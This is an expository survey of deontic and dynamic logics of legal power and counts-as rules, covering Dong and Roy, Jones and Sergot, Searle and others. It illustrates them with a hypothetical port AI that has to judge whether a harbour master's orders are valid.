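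Even with an express permission, the wrong people can count as having a power. Sergot notices that, in the logic, if two people may bring something about together, then each of them may bring it about. Suppose the harbour master and her clerk may close the port together, she by signing the closure and he by publishing it. Then the clerk may bring about a closure, so by Lindahl's definition he has the power to close the port.

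Lindahl's formula also leaves out intention, because its action operator does not represent it. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing brings it about that a driver must stop, and she is allowed to step onto it, so under the formula she has a legal power over the driver. Forty years later, Lindahl and Reidhav gave a definition that requires the effect to depend on a show of intention, which excludes the pedestrian.

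### Why permission is the wrong starting point

Some duties may even need to be explained in terms of powers. Sergot quotes Makinson's suggestion that x owes a duty to y if y has the power to start legal action against x should x fail to perform it. This needs refinement, since people can also bring hopeless lawsuits against those who owe them nothing. But if something like it is right, we cannot complete a theory of duties first and add powers later.

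*The Order of Physical Law* (2025) traces the difficulty to standard deontic logic, which describes duties and permissions but has no means of changing them, so any change in the rules must come from outside the logic. The designers of eFLINT, a language for specifying norms, therefore included power alongside obligation, permission and prohibition. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) gives the example of signing a purchase agreement, a power that creates an obligation to pay.

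Lindahl's formula does describe a change, but under the success axiom, "Alba brings it about that captains must stay out" is true only if captains really must stay out. The port's AI starts with only a message from Alba and has to find out whether the message created a duty. It needs a rule for inferring the duty from the message that applies whether or not Alba was allowed to send it. Dong and Roy's own logic treats an official act as an operation that changes what is obligatory, while Andrew Jones and Sergot start from rules under which sending the message counts as closing the port.

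## How can a logic represent the exercise of a power?

The statement "Captains must stay out" describes the port at one moment. An order to close the port changes the situation, so a logic of official acts needs formulas that relate the situation before the order to the situation after it. Computer scientists needed such formulas to reason about programs, which turn one state of a machine into another, and dynamic logic grew out of that work.

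In dynamic logic, [a]X means that X holds after every way of doing the action a, while ⟨a⟩X means that someone can do a and that X holds after at least one way of doing it. The difference matters most when a is impossible. Nothing comes after an impossible action, so [a]X is then true whatever X is, and ⟨a⟩X is false.

*Modelling Legal Contracts as Processes* uses this notation to state two principles about legal power. If x has the power to create a legal relation, then x can exercise that power, and the relation holds in every state that follows. Neither principle mentions permission, so both can be true of the priest who marries a couple against his church's orders. But neither defines what it means to have a power, which Dong and Roy try to do.

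### Ranking situations by what one person owes another

Dong and Roy start with a set of possible situations, called states, and rank them separately for every ordered pair of people. Standard deontic logic, by contrast, only specifies each world's ideal versions. In their notation, w ≤(i→j) u means that u is at least as good as w with respect to i's duties to j. A state in which a ship waits outside a closed port might rank high for the captain's duties to the port and low for his duties to the owner of the cargo.

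To find i's duties to j in a given state, one looks at the states that rank at least as high as it does and picks out the best. If X is true in all of the best ones, i owes it to j that X. Duties can also be conditional. O(i→j)(X/Y) means that, given Y, i owes it to j that X, and it holds when X is true in the best states in which Y is true. (The full definition is longer, because an infinite ranking may have no best states.)

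In their main example, Ivy uses a parking space where drivers must display a permit. In the ranking for what she owes the city, the state in which she parks without displaying a permit comes below the others, so if she parks, she has a duty to display one. The two states in which she doesn't park rank equally, so if she doesn't park, she is free to display a permit or not.

Ivy parks without a permit. She has broken a duty, but she doesn't owe a fine yet, and no state in the model contains a fine. The city gets a claim to the money only when an officer with the power to do so confirms the violation and issues a ticket.

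### What the ticket changes

Dong and Roy describe the officer's possible acts in a second, smaller structure, a deontic action model. It has four parts:

- a finite list of actions;
- a precondition for each action, which must be true before anyone can do it (a seller, for instance, must own the goods);
- a postcondition for each action, which determines what facts it makes true or false;
- a ranking of the actions for each pair of people, which determines how the acts change what one owes the other.

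The official need not be one of the pair. A registrar changes what two other people owe each other.

John, the parking officer, has two actions, and neither ranks above the other. The first is to confirm a violation. Its precondition is that the car is parked and shows no permit, and its postcondition is that "Ivy pays a fine" becomes true. The second is not to confirm a violation. Its precondition is that the car shows a permit or isn't parked, and it leaves "Ivy pays a fine" false.

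The next step is to combine the two structures in what Dong and Roy call a lexicographic update. Each state forms a pair with every action whose precondition it meets, and these pairs are the new states. Their ranking follows this rule:

(w, a) ≤ (w′, a′) if and only if a < a′, or a and a′ rank equally and w ≤ w′.

The pairs are ordered first by their actions, and the old ranking of the states matters only when the actions rank equally. Similarly, a dictionary orders words by their second letters only when their first letters match. If two actions aren't ranked relative to each other, neither are the pairs that contain them.

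In the parking example, only one state can combine with "confirm", the one in which Ivy is parked without a permit. The other three combine with "do not confirm". John's two actions are not ranked against each other, so Ivy's state is no longer ranked against the other three. The only state that now ranks at least as high as hers is her own, and she pays a fine in it, so she owes the city a fine. The ranking among the other three states has not changed.

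John's superior, Mary, can cancel the ticket. Her act makes "Ivy pays a fine" false again and puts Ivy's state back below the others, which restores the original model. Under the update rule, this works only if Mary's model ranks her action for the illegally parked car below her action for the other cases. Dong and Roy don't mention such a ranking when they describe her model, and without it Ivy's state would stay cut off from the others.

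Dong and Roy concede that the example also has an odd result. After the ticket, Ivy's state is the only one that counts in working out her duties, so everything true in it is obligatory. She must pay the fine, but she must also be parked without a permit. They trace this to a principle of their logic, O(X/X), which means that given X, X is obligatory. They say that most ranking-based theories of conditional duty have the same problem, and that fixing it would take a completely different approach.

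They regard this as a defect in their account of duties, not their account of powers. The two accounts are hard to separate in this example, though, because Ivy's duty to pay arises in the same way as her absurd duty to be parked illegally. The update first makes it true that she pays, and she then has a duty to pay because she pays in the only state left. The example therefore cannot represent a driver who owes a fine and hasn't paid it. A larger model, with separate states for paying and not paying, would avoid this.

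### When does an action amount to a power?

Dong and Roy give two definitions of power. In both, T stands for any legal position between two people j and k, such as Ivy's duty to pay the city, and i is the person who may have a power over T.

By the global definition, i has a power regarding T if i can do an action after which T holds, that is, if ⟨a⟩T is true for some action a in i's action model. If there is no such action, j and k have an immunity against i.

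This definition produces empty powers. Suppose Ivy has parked with her permit on display. John can record that there is no violation, and afterwards she still has a duty to display a permit whenever she parks. By the global definition, he therefore has a power regarding that duty, though his act does not change it. For the same reason, Brun would have a power regarding the board's ability to dismiss him, because he can close the port and the board can still dismiss him afterwards.

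The global definition of immunity also gives the wrong result. If every act available to an official would end a landowner's title to her land, then no act of his leaves her with the title, so by this definition she has an immunity against him regarding it. People normally want an immunity to prevent such a loss.

The local definition depends on whether T holds now. If it does, i has a power regarding T when i can make T stop holding, so that ⟨a⟩¬T is true for some a. j and k have an immunity when T still holds after anything i can do, so that [a]T is true for every a. If T doesn't hold now, a power is the ability to make it hold. Under this definition, John has no power over Ivy's general duty to display a permit. The board has an immunity against Brun, provided that his action model contains no act that removes its power to dismiss him.

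The drawback of this repair is that it ties each power to a particular moment. At eleven on Monday morning, Alba has the power to give captains a duty to stay out. At one o'clock they already have the duty, so she has the power to remove it instead. Nobody can have both powers at once. Dong and Roy acknowledge that the local definition covers individual instances of a legal ability, not the general type. A rule such as "the harbour master may close the port for up to 72 hours" describes a type. An AI using this logic would do best to treat the action model as its lasting record of the office's powers, and to use the local definition to find out what someone can change at a given time.

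### Spending 600 euros on a limit of 500

Dong and Roy take their second example from the German rule on agents who ignore their instructions. A woman hires an agent to buy supplies for her house and tells him not to spend more than 500 euros. He buys goods for 600. The sale is valid, so she owns the goods and owes the shop 600 euros, although the agent has broken his contract with her.

The model uses the same ranking of possible outcomes for what the client owes the shop and for what the agent owes the client, and the sale reverses that ranking.

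| Outcome | Rank before the sale | Rank after the sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shop keeps the goods, and the client does not pay 600 euros | Best | Worst |
| The agent does nothing about the goods or the money | Middle | Middle |
| The client has the goods and pays 600 euros | Worst | Best |

The reversal occurs because the agent's action model ranks the parts of the sale in the opposite order to the states, and the update gives the ranking of actions priority over the ranking of states. Before the sale, the client had no duty to pay the shop 600 euros, and afterwards she has one. The agent therefore had the power to create that duty, under both the local and the global definitions.

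Dong and Roy say that the ranking of actions represents only their legal effect, so a high rank does not imply approval. To represent whether an act is permitted, they use a special statement, V, which means that a violation has occurred. This device goes back to Anderson and Kanger. An action a is permitted if ⟨a⟩¬V is true, that is, if the person can do a without a violation afterwards. In the agent's purchase, the sale's postcondition makes V true, so the agent was not permitted to buy the goods, though he had the power to.

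This distinguishes the two ports that Lindahl's formula could not tell apart. Their rules now differ only in where they place the statement "the harbour master has consulted the pilots". In Alba's port it belongs in the postcondition of a closure, so a closure without consultation makes V true. In the neighbouring port, where such a closure is void, it belongs in the precondition.

Preconditions and postconditions provide much of what a logic needs to represent the exercise of a power. *Formalizing flint* (van Gessel and Goossens, 2025) describes ongoing work on a dynamic logic for FLINT, a framework for recording interpretations of legal texts. FLINT represents norms as preconditions and consequences of actions, without using the traditional notions of obligation and permission.

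Dong and Roy's formulas don't include the 500-euro limit. They stipulate that the sale makes V true, so somebody must already have compared the price with the limit. V also doesn't record who broke a rule or which rule they broke, and a port board reading about Alba's closure would want to know both. Designers could record both fairly easily by using a separate marker for each rule and each person.

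Void acts cause a deeper problem. When Alba orders the port reopened on Tuesday evening, she no longer meets the precondition for reopening it, so the logic correctly makes her order ineffective. But ⟨a⟩¬V is false for any action that a person cannot do, so the logic also implies that Alba was not permitted to reopen the port, even if no rule forbids a former harbour master from sending such a message. Replacing ⟨a⟩¬V with [a]¬V would make every void act permitted, including the forged board resolution. Neither formula can separate the harmless void act from the forbidden one, because the logic treats both as actions that cannot be done. The prohibition on forgery has to apply to a different action, such as producing the document.

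### Long formulas and proper names

Dong and Roy prove that their logic is complete, which means that its axioms suffice to derive every formula that is true in all of its models. They do this with "reduction axioms", which replace a statement about what holds after an act with a statement about what holds before it. For a simple fact p, the axiom is:

[a]p ↔ (Pre(a) → Post(a)(p))

In words, p holds after a if and only if, supposing a's precondition is true now, so is the condition that a's postcondition sets for p. Similar axioms cover duties. Statements about powers therefore reduce to statements about duties and facts before the act, which gives Dong and Roy some of what attracted Lindahl to defining power as permission. But their reduction is much harder to read than his. The formula for a duty that exists after an act fills several lines and mostly repeats the update rule in symbols.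 They admit that it gives little insight into how powers relate to duties, and that it remains to be seen whether we can learn anything new about Hohfeld's scheme from their logic.

The logic also does not represent offices. Its rankings are between named people, from a finite list that the designers fix in advance. The name on an action model, such as John's, is only a reminder for the reader and has no mathematical role. When Brun replaces Alba, the AI needs an action model for Brun.

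Designers can prepare for this by writing a copy of the harbour master's actions for each possible successor. Brun's copy would have "Brun is harbour master" among its preconditions, and the board's act of appointing him would make that statement true. Alba's closure survives her dismissal, as it should, without any special rule, because an update with a single action leaves the existing rankings as they were. But if the ranking represents the captains' duty as one owed to Alba, they still owe it to her after she has gone. Someone without a copy can't become harbour master until the designers add one, and nothing in the logic identifies all the copies as belonging to one office. The designers could instead treat the harbour master as an agent in its own right, but then the AI would need a logic of roles to work out which human being's acts are the harbour master's.

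### Statements with legal consequences

Dong and Roy build on an earlier proposal by Markovich, who describes each legal position by what follows from it. On her account, x has a duty to y to do something if, necessarily, whenever x fails to do it, y gets a claim against the judiciary to have x make up for the failure. A court must have established the failure, since the account deals only with facts that the legal system recognises. She deliberately leaves y's power to sue out of this definition, because in some cases the authorities start proceedings themselves, and because children have rights although the law doesn't let them act on their own behalf.

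Markovich treats powers the same way. x has a power over y if, necessarily, when x makes a certain kind of legal statement, one of y's positions changes, so that y gains or loses a duty or a power. Markovich understands "statement" broadly, so a customer who silently puts money on the counter and takes a bar of chocolate has made one. x has a disability if it is possible for x to make the statement without changing any of y's positions. For example, Markovich could sign a document before witnesses to transfer Trump Tower to her reader, but the reader would still not own it.

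Markovich's account of disability fits Alba's message on Tuesday rather well. In Dong and Roy's logic, Alba can't perform the reopening, so the model doesn't represent her attempt. In Markovich's, Alba can say the words without any legal result, which matches the AI's situation, since it would find a message in its inbox that has no legal effect.

Markovich represents the exercise of a power with an idea from the logic of public announcements. In that logic, when someone announces a fact, the listeners discard all the possibilities in which it is false. In her model, an exercise of power removes every state in which the person doesn't make the statement, and the new legal position holds in those that remain. This is simpler than an action model with its own rankings, but Dong and Roy point out that the removed states don't come back. Mary could not cancel the ticket and restore Ivy's original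 position, and it is hard to see how Brun could lift a closure.

Markovich also concedes that her formula allows "trivial" powers. If every captain must carry a pilot anyway, a captain still has that duty after the port's clerk makes a remark, and the formula doesn't require the remark to have caused the duty. The global definition has the same problem, and Dong and Roy's local definition is largely a response to it.

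Her logic treats the judiciary as a single party, which is closer to an office than anything in Dong and Roy's. A refinement for appeals uses one symbol for a court and another for the court above it. These symbols stay the same when judges retire, but no formula determines which human's judgment counts as the court's.

### Tables of claims

van Eijck and Ju (2016), in *Modelling Legal Relations*, use much simpler materials. Each state comes with tables. One table lists the facts that each person is able to change. Two others list claims: the facts that one person can require another to change, and those that one person can require another to leave alone. A person can do two main kinds of thing, which are to switch a fact between true and false and to switch an entry in the tables of claims. Exercising a legal power means doing the latter.

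Because ability and duty have separate tables, a bankrupt debtor can have a duty to pay that he cannot perform. The language can also describe combined actions, such as doing one thing after another or choosing between two. In the paper's example, buying a train ticket and then boarding the train is permitted if buying the ticket is permitted now and boarding is permitted in the state that results. The same analysis could apply to a harbour master who consults the pilots and then closes the port, whereas Dong and Roy's logic has no operator for such sequences.

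van Eijck and Ju also include knowledge. Suppose Bob is having a heart attack and Anne, a doctor, doesn't know it. She has a duty to help him but doesn't know that she has it. When somebody tells her, she acquires what they call a knowledge-based obligation. They use this to define when one person has a duty to inform another: it is when the information would turn an obligation into a knowledge-based one. The distinction would be useful in the port, where a captain still at sea may have a duty to stay out before he has heard about the closure. Dong and Roy leave knowledge out.

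This version models powers very roughly. Everybody can give up claims and impose new duties, and the main restriction is that nobody can change the claims others have on them. A harbour master therefore has the same legal powers as a tourist. Dong and Roy add that the model excludes cases in which a third party changes the relations between two others, so it cannot represent a registrar marrying a couple. Van Eijck and Ju also leave conflicts between a person's roles, such as parent and employee, outside the scope of their paper.

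They avoid conflicting duties with a rule that makes a new duty ineffective if it clashes with an existing one. If the board has already given Brun a duty not to close the port and the health ministry then orders him to close it, the ministry's order creates no duty. Few institutions would want this rule, because the earlier order always prevails, whatever the rank of those who gave it.

A later draft, *Modelling Legal Relations With Dynamic Logic* (van Eijck and Ju, 2016), calls the model "a gross oversimplification" because it has no representation of time. Every duty falls due at the very next step, so the formal language cannot express the fixed-period car rental that the draft uses to introduce its approach. Van Eijck and Ju later published *Modeling dynamics of legal relations with dynamic logic* (2024), with Tianwen Xu as a co-author of the journal version. Its models specify people's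 powers alongside their abilities and claims, so people need not all have the same powers, and its logic has a sound and complete proof system.

### Duties that last

To express a closure of 72 hours, a logic has to represent time. Rong and Ding (2025) present such a logic in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*. "STIT" is short for "sees to it that", and [a]p means that agent a's choice guarantees that p is true, whatever anyone else does. Time moves in steps. Xp means that p is true at the next step, and another operator means "until".

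The logic can use "until" to express a duty that continues. Rong and Ding's example is a borrower who must pay interest every year until she repays the loan. Similarly, a closure gives captains a duty to stay out until Thursday noon or until the harbour master lifts it, whichever comes first. Dong and Roy's rankings change only with another update, so in their logic the port would remain closed on Friday unless the designers treated the passing of the deadline as an action.

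Rong and Ding offer two formulas for a legal power. The simpler one is ◇[a]XY, which means that agent a can now make a choice that guarantees the legal position Y at the next step. The delay is necessary because in this logic nobody can change what people ought to do now, only what they will have to do later. Rong and Ding admit that the length of the delay is arbitrary and that ◇ means physical possibility, which Hohfeld distinguished from legal power. Under this formula, Brun would have no power to close the port while he was on his boat without a phone signal.

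Their alternative is □G′([a]Z → XY). It means that, now and at every later time, if a does Z, then Y holds at the next step. The formula is true of Brun on his boat, because an order from him would close the port if he could send one. But it is also true of anyone who can never do Z. A dead king will never sign anything, so by this definition he has the power to bring about any Y by signing. A workable definition would probably also have to require that a holds the office.

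Rong and Ding think ◇[a]XY has an advantage over rival approaches because it is general, covering all the choices open to a person. Dong and Roy have to list the actions in a particular action model, so they can say only that someone has a power in that model. Neither Markovich's formal language nor van Eijck and Ju's can express that there is some action by which a person could bring about a result.

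Because of that generality, two officials can't have conflicting powers in this logic. In STIT logic, any combination of choices by different people is possible. Suppose Brun can guarantee that captains will have a duty to stay out at the next step, and a health officer can guarantee that they won't. If both used their powers at the same moment, captains would and would not have the duty. A port with two such officials therefore has to decide whose order prevails, and the other official then has no power, in the sense of ◇[a]XY, to guarantee the result. This seems better than letting the earlier order win automatically, since it forces the people who write the rules to settle the question.

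The logic is decidable, which means that a computer with enough time and memory can always determine whether a formula could be true. An AI that checked its instructions this way would never search forever, but it might need a great deal of time and memory. The models that the procedure has to search can have on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, where n grows with the length of the formula. For n = 10, that number has more than 300 digits. Rong and Ding call their estimate very rough and expect that a better one is possible, but even the improved bound would be doubly exponential.

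More seriously, as they also acknowledge, the logic has no account of why duties persist or end. A formula can state that captains must stay out until Thursday noon, but unless the rules also state what happens to the closure when Alba loses her post on Tuesday, the logic doesn't settle whether it continues. Dong and Roy's updates preserve her closure automatically but can't end it on time. Rong and Ding's formulas have the opposite problem. Rong and Ding suggest, without developing the idea, that a better theory would treat rights as something like tokens, which people keep by default and can hand to one another or to groups.

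In all of these logics, the reasoning starts after somebody has decided which legal act took place. Dong and Roy call the acts in their models "pure" deontic actions and leave it to other theories to explain how signing a document or speaking produces one. Markovich also says she deals with facts already inside the legal system. John's action model begins with "confirm the violation" and leaves out the slip of paper, the windscreen and the possibility that the handwriting is someone else's.

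## How does an act come to count as an official act?

When a parking officer puts a slip of paper under a windscreen wiper, the driver owes the city money. A rule must connect the slip to the debt. The best-known account of such rules is John Searle's formula, "X counts as Y in context C". Here, the slip (X) counts as a ticket (Y) under the city's parking rules (C). Searle proposed the formula in the 1960s, based a general theory of institutions on it in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) and revised the theory in *Making the Social World* (2010).

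### Searle's formula

Searle distinguishes brute facts, which don't depend on any institution, from institutional facts, which do. It is a brute fact that there is snow near the summit of Mount Everest, and an institutional fact that a certain woman is president. Hindriks, in *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology*, traces the idea to Elizabeth Anscombe, who observed that sending someone a piece of paper amounts to sending a bill only where people already buy and sell.

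Searle makes a parallel distinction between two kinds of rule. Regulative rules govern things that people could do anyway, such as the rule of etiquette that diners should cut food with the knife in the right hand. Constitutive rules make new kinds of act possible, such as scoring a touchdown, which nobody could do before American football had rules. According to Searle, constitutive rules have the counts-as form, while regulative rules have the form "Do X" or "If Y, do X".

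The Y in the formula usually stands for what Searle calls a status function, which something can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. A president can veto a law only because people accept her as president, whereas a screwdriver can turn screws because of its shape. Most status functions carry "deontic powers", Searle's name for the rights and duties that come with a status, such as the president's right to veto legislation. His term covers Hohfeld's claims, privileges and duties as well as legal powers, so a deontic power is often not a power in Hohfeld's sense.

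People only need to accept a general rule, not each case that falls under it. Searle imagines a banknote that falls through a crack in the floor of the printing works. Nobody ever sees it, but it is still money because people accept the rule about notes of that kind. Similarly, a harbour master's order can close the port before any captain has read it.

Counts-as rules can build on each other, because the Y of one rule can be the X of the next. A president's order might depend on these three:

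| What happens (X) | What it counts as (Y) | What else must be true (C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pen leaves ink marks on paper | Writing a name | The marks are letters that spell the name |
| A woman writes her name below a text | Signing the text | She means to approve the text |
| She signs an instruction to a department | Issuing a presidential order | She is president, and the instruction is within her powers |

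The condition in the last row, that she is president, is also an institutional fact and depends on its own chain, in which marks on ballot papers count as votes and a majority of votes counts as an election victory. An AI that receives an order therefore has to check at least two chains, one for the document and one for the person.

Hindriks thinks the further step from the order to the department's duty to carry it out needs a different sort of rule. He reserves the term "constitutive rule" for rules that give the conditions for having a status, and calls rules that set out what the status involves "status rules". For example, the rule that notes issued by the Federal Reserve are money in the United States is a constitutive rule. The rule that money is a means of exchange is a status rule, and it also applies in countries with different notes. Likewise, two ports can appoint their harbour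 masters in different ways but give them the same powers.

In 2005 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a president may sign a bill by directing a subordinate to affix the president's signature, for example with an autopen, a machine that reproduces signatures. The signing counts as the president's act even though the subordinate physically performs it.

### Jones and Sergot's logic

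Jones and Sergot turned the counts-as relation into a logic in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996). They write A ⇒ₛ B for "A counts as B in institution s". Their main interest is in acts, which they describe with the operator E, for bringing something about. The general pattern is:

E(x, A) ⇒ₛ E(y, B)

In words, x's act of bringing about A counts, in s, as a means by which y brings about B. Carmo explains that x and y can be different, in which case x acts on y's behalf, and that y can be the institution itself. The pattern fits the autopen case, with x as the subordinate and y as the president. It doesn't require x to have permission, so the priest who marries a couple against his church's orders can break a duty and still marry them.

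The logic of the conditional is deliberately weak. If a signature counts as hiring a clerk and also counts as enrolling her in a pension scheme, then it counts as doing both. Jones and Sergot left out the converse, that whatever counts as bringing about two things together counts as bringing about each of them. *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, by Sileno, Boer and van Engers, quotes their reason. When a registrar says "I pronounce you man and wife", her words count as making the couple married. But "they are married" is logically equivalent to "they are married, and either Nixon is impeached or they are married". If the converse were valid, her words would also count as making it true that either Nixon is impeached or the couple are married, which is a bizarre conclusion.

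A second operator represents what holds according to the institution. RₛA means that A is the case according to the rules of s. (Jones and Sergot write it with a D, and Carmo with an R.) It obeys the axiom K, so an institution that recognises A, and recognises that A implies B, also recognises B. It also obeys D, so no institution recognises both A and its opposite. Two "bridging principles" connect the operator to the conditional:

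- (A ⇒ₛ B) → Rₛ(A → B). If A counts as B in s, then according to s, A implies B.
- (A ⇒ₛ B) → (A → RₛA). If A counts as something in s and A happens, then according to s, A has happened.

Suppose a manager signs a clerk's letter of appointment. The logic takes seven lines to get from the signature to the employer's duty to pay her:

1. E(manager, letter signed) ⇒ₛ E(employer, clerk hired). This is a counts-as rule of s.
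2. E(manager, letter signed). The manager signs.
3. Rₛ E(manager, letter signed). This follows from lines 1 and 2 by the second bridging principle.
4. Rₛ(E(manager, letter signed) → E(employer, clerk hired)). This follows from line 1 by the first bridging principle.
5. Rₛ E(employer, clerk hired). This follows from lines 3 and 4 by K.
6. Rₛ(E(employer, clerk hired) → O E(employer, clerk paid)). According to s, an employer who hires a clerk must pay her.
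7. Rₛ O E(employer, clerk paid). This follows from lines 5 and 6 by K.

Hindriks would call line 6 a status rule. Jones and Sergot accept that an institution has such conditionals as well as counts-as rules. Because the chain runs inside Rₛ, the derivation also avoids a dispute about whether counts-as is transitive, that is, whether A counts as C if A counts as B and B counts as C.

The last line means that, according to s, the employer has a duty to pay. It doesn't follow that the employer has that duty, because Jones and Sergot reject the principle RₛA → A. An institution can be wrong about brute facts, as when a court finds that a man fired a gun he never touched. Two institutions can also disagree. For example, the clerk might owe her employer unpaid overtime according to the company's handbook but not according to the law.

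Carmo gives the example of a group of Mafia killers with the code "when one kills, all kill". If one member, acting alone, kills a man, then according to the group they all killed him, but a court with different rules doesn't have to agree.

An AI that answers to an office therefore needs a further rule, outside the derivation, that requires it to act on what holds according to a particular institution. When only one legal system matters, Carmo allows treating recognition by that system as truth and dropping the counts-as operator. This would simplify the port's AI considerably, but it would also hide the choice of institution. That choice matters because a few former officials could write rules under which Alba's messages still count as the harbour master's orders, and the seven lines would work equally well under those rules.

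The second bridging principle makes recognition automatic. If the manager signs the letter and it is then lost, the clerk is hired according to s, even though nobody in the company knows. This describes the law reasonably well in many cases, but it doesn't describe the AI's position, because the AI has to start from a record that may be missing or forged.

The logic also leaves little room for exceptions. If line 1 is a rule of s and the manager has signed, the clerk is hired according to s whatever else is true, even if someone forced the manager to sign. Rule writers have to put every exception into the first half of line 1, for instance by replacing "signed" with "signed freely".

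### Classification and constitution

In *On the Logic of Constitutive Rules*, Grossi, Meyer and Dignum start from the simpler idea that counts-as statements classify things. They distinguish three readings of these statements. Contextual classification is the weakest, and constitutive rules are the strongest.

Their basic tool is an operator [s], where [s]A means that A is the case in normative system s. *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, by Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, summarises it from an earlier article by the same three. The context s is a set of possible worlds, and [s]A is true if A holds in every one of them. These need not be the ideal worlds of deontic logic. Cyclists might ride through the park illegally in some of them, but if the park's rules classify bicycles as vehicles, a bicycle is a vehicle in all of them.

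A first attempt at "A counts as B in s" is then [s](A → B). It lets in too much, because any A implies a logical truth in every world. A pilot's sneeze would count as the port's being open or not open. Grossi and his colleagues therefore add that the implication must not hold in all worlds whatsoever:

[s](A → B) and ¬[∀](A → B)

Here [∀] means "in every world, inside or outside the context". They call a rule that meets both conditions a proper classificatory rule. Sileno and colleagues repeat Grossi's example of a park that doesn't admit vehicles:

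- Constitutive: in this system, conveyances that transport people or goods count as vehicles.
- Classificatory: bicycles are always conveyances that transport people or goods.
- Proper classificatory: in this system, bicycles count as vehicles.

The third statement follows from the other two, and only the second holds everywhere. The first and third both satisfy the formula, so the formula does not show which is the source. Grossi and colleagues reserve the strong sense of "constitutive rule" for the rules that define the context. If the park's managers want to let bicycles in, they have to amend the first statement or add an exception to it. Deleting the third would have no effect, because it would still follow from the other two. An AI asked why it turned a cyclist away should likewise cite the first statement.

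"Context" can mean a particular context or the type that many contexts share, and Yamada, in *Count-as Conditionals*, wonders whether recent work pays enough attention to the difference. An auction on a given Monday is a particular context, and auctions in general are a type. The rule that a raised hand counts as a bid belongs to the type, but whether a particular raised hand counted as a bid depends on what was happening in the room. In Jones and Sergot's notation, a natural solution is to use s for the institution and include the circumstances in A, where the AI can check them.

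Treating counts-as as classification works better for things than for acts. If bicycles count as vehicles, then whatever isn't a vehicle isn't a bicycle. This inference, called contraposition, is harmless for bicycles, but it turns the auction rule "raising a hand counts as bidding" into "not bidding counts as not raising a hand". Herzig and colleagues report that logicians disagree about whether counts-as should allow this. It sounds wrong in the auction because raising a hand creates the bid, but not bidding doesn't keep the hand down.

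### Acts with lasting effects

Sileno and colleagues distinguish static rules, such as "bicycles count as vehicles", from event rules, under which one event counts as another. They use the example of a bidder who raises her hand to bid. A static rule can't explain the bid, because it links two states that hold at the same time, and the bid stands after she lowers her hand. The president's order likewise stays in force long after she signs it.

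To represent both kinds of rule, Sileno and colleagues extend Petri nets, diagrams that engineers use to model processes. A Petri net has transitions and places, which can hold tokens. A transition can fire when every place leading into it holds a token. It removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places that follow. In the auction, raising a hand fires a transition that puts a token in the place for bids, and lowering the hand doesn't remove it. Sileno and colleagues represent the static rules by adding ordinary logical conditionals to the diagram.

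Sileno and colleagues define institutional power as a disposition. A president has the power to veto laws even when there is no bill on her desk, just as sugar is soluble even in a dry jar. This definition comes closer to describing the lasting power of an office than Dong and Roy's local definition, which covers only what someone can change at a given moment. Sileno and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very broad, since it includes breaking the law. It implies that a thief exercises an institutional power, which is the result that Lindahl and Reidhav wanted to avoid.

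Sileno and colleagues also borrow three questions from Hart about a power: who is qualified to use it, how that person must perform the act, and what subject matter the power covers. In the port, Alba's message after her dismissal fails on qualification. Brun's remark that the fog looks bad enough to close the port fails on performance, and his declaration that nobody can dismiss him fails on subject matter. An AI that checked the three separately could tell each sender what was wrong.

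They describe institutional facts as supervening on brute facts, which means that an institutional fact can't change unless some brute fact changes too. The port's AI could use this to audit its record of who holds the office. If the record has changed, something outside it, such as a board meeting, should explain the change. If nothing does, someone may have tampered with the record.

Herzig and colleagues formalize the event-based reading in a compact logic that divides basic facts into physical and institutional ones. An action makes a basic fact true or false, but people can act directly only on physical facts. Institutional facts change through counts-as rules, each of which belongs to a role. Holding a role is also an institutional fact, so it can change too.

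Their main example involves farmers who pump water from several basins. Pumping from the first basin also lowers the level in the second, whoever does the pumping. This is causation. If a policeman puts up a prohibition sign at a basin, the farmers lose their permission to pump from it. This is counting-as, and it depends on his role. If someone who isn't a policeman puts up the same sign, the farmers keep their permission, unless another rule gives that person's act the same effect.

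The logic handles much of the harbour case. While Alba is harbour master, she closes the port by filing a closure order. When the board replaces her, the role passes to Brun, and the port stays closed because nothing has changed that fact. Alba's later message changes a physical fact, since the system now contains a message, but no rule makes it reopen the port. Sending the message is a real action in this logic, unlike in Dong and Roy's, so the rules can permit or forbid it independently of its legal effect.

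The logic is also relatively easy to compute with. Checking whether a formula could be true is as hard as in ordinary propositional logic, though reasoning about what someone can achieve by a series of actions is harder.

However, no act within the logic can change its rules, there is only one institution, and the role is the only condition a counts-as rule can include. Representing the neighbouring port, where a closure without consultation is void, would require an awkward device such as a special role for harbour masters who have already consulted the pilots. An act also takes effect in every role the person holds. If Brun is both harbour master and chairman of the sailing club, and signing a certain form has consequences in both roles, he can't sign for the club alone.

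*Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026) likewise treats official acts as events that create and remove powers and duties. In its model, an act has the effects that the rules prescribe even if the person lacked the power to perform it. The power affects only whether the act was legitimate. If a reopening message reopens the port under the port's rules, Alba's message would reopen it on Tuesday evening, though the model would classify the message as illegitimate. An AI that answers to an office would need rules under which an act takes effect only if the person holds the required role.

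### Do institutions need statuses?

Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala argued in 2015 that constitutive rules are just regulative rules with new terms added. Roversi compares their argument to one the legal philosopher Alf Ross made in 1957. Ross imagined a tribe who believe that anyone who eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû", and that anyone who is tû-tû must be purified. The tribe could drop the word without loss and simply require anyone who eats the chief's food to be purified. Ross thought that legal terms such as "ownership" work the same way.

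Hindriks had already accepted much of this in his earlier article. He describes a society in which the first person to occupy a piece of land has the exclusive right to use it, although the members have no word for property. In his view, they still have a simple form of property, so Searle was wrong to think that institutions need language to represent their statuses. But Hindriks also rejects the conclusion that statuses are only a way of talking. Physicists can define "electron" by the role that electrons play in a theory without implying that electrons don't exist. Similarly, a status can exist because people accept the rules that give it a role.

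Roversi defends constitutive rules on different grounds, relying on the intuition that they make possible new activities, new ways of talking and even new objects. He doesn't think they need a counts-as structure.

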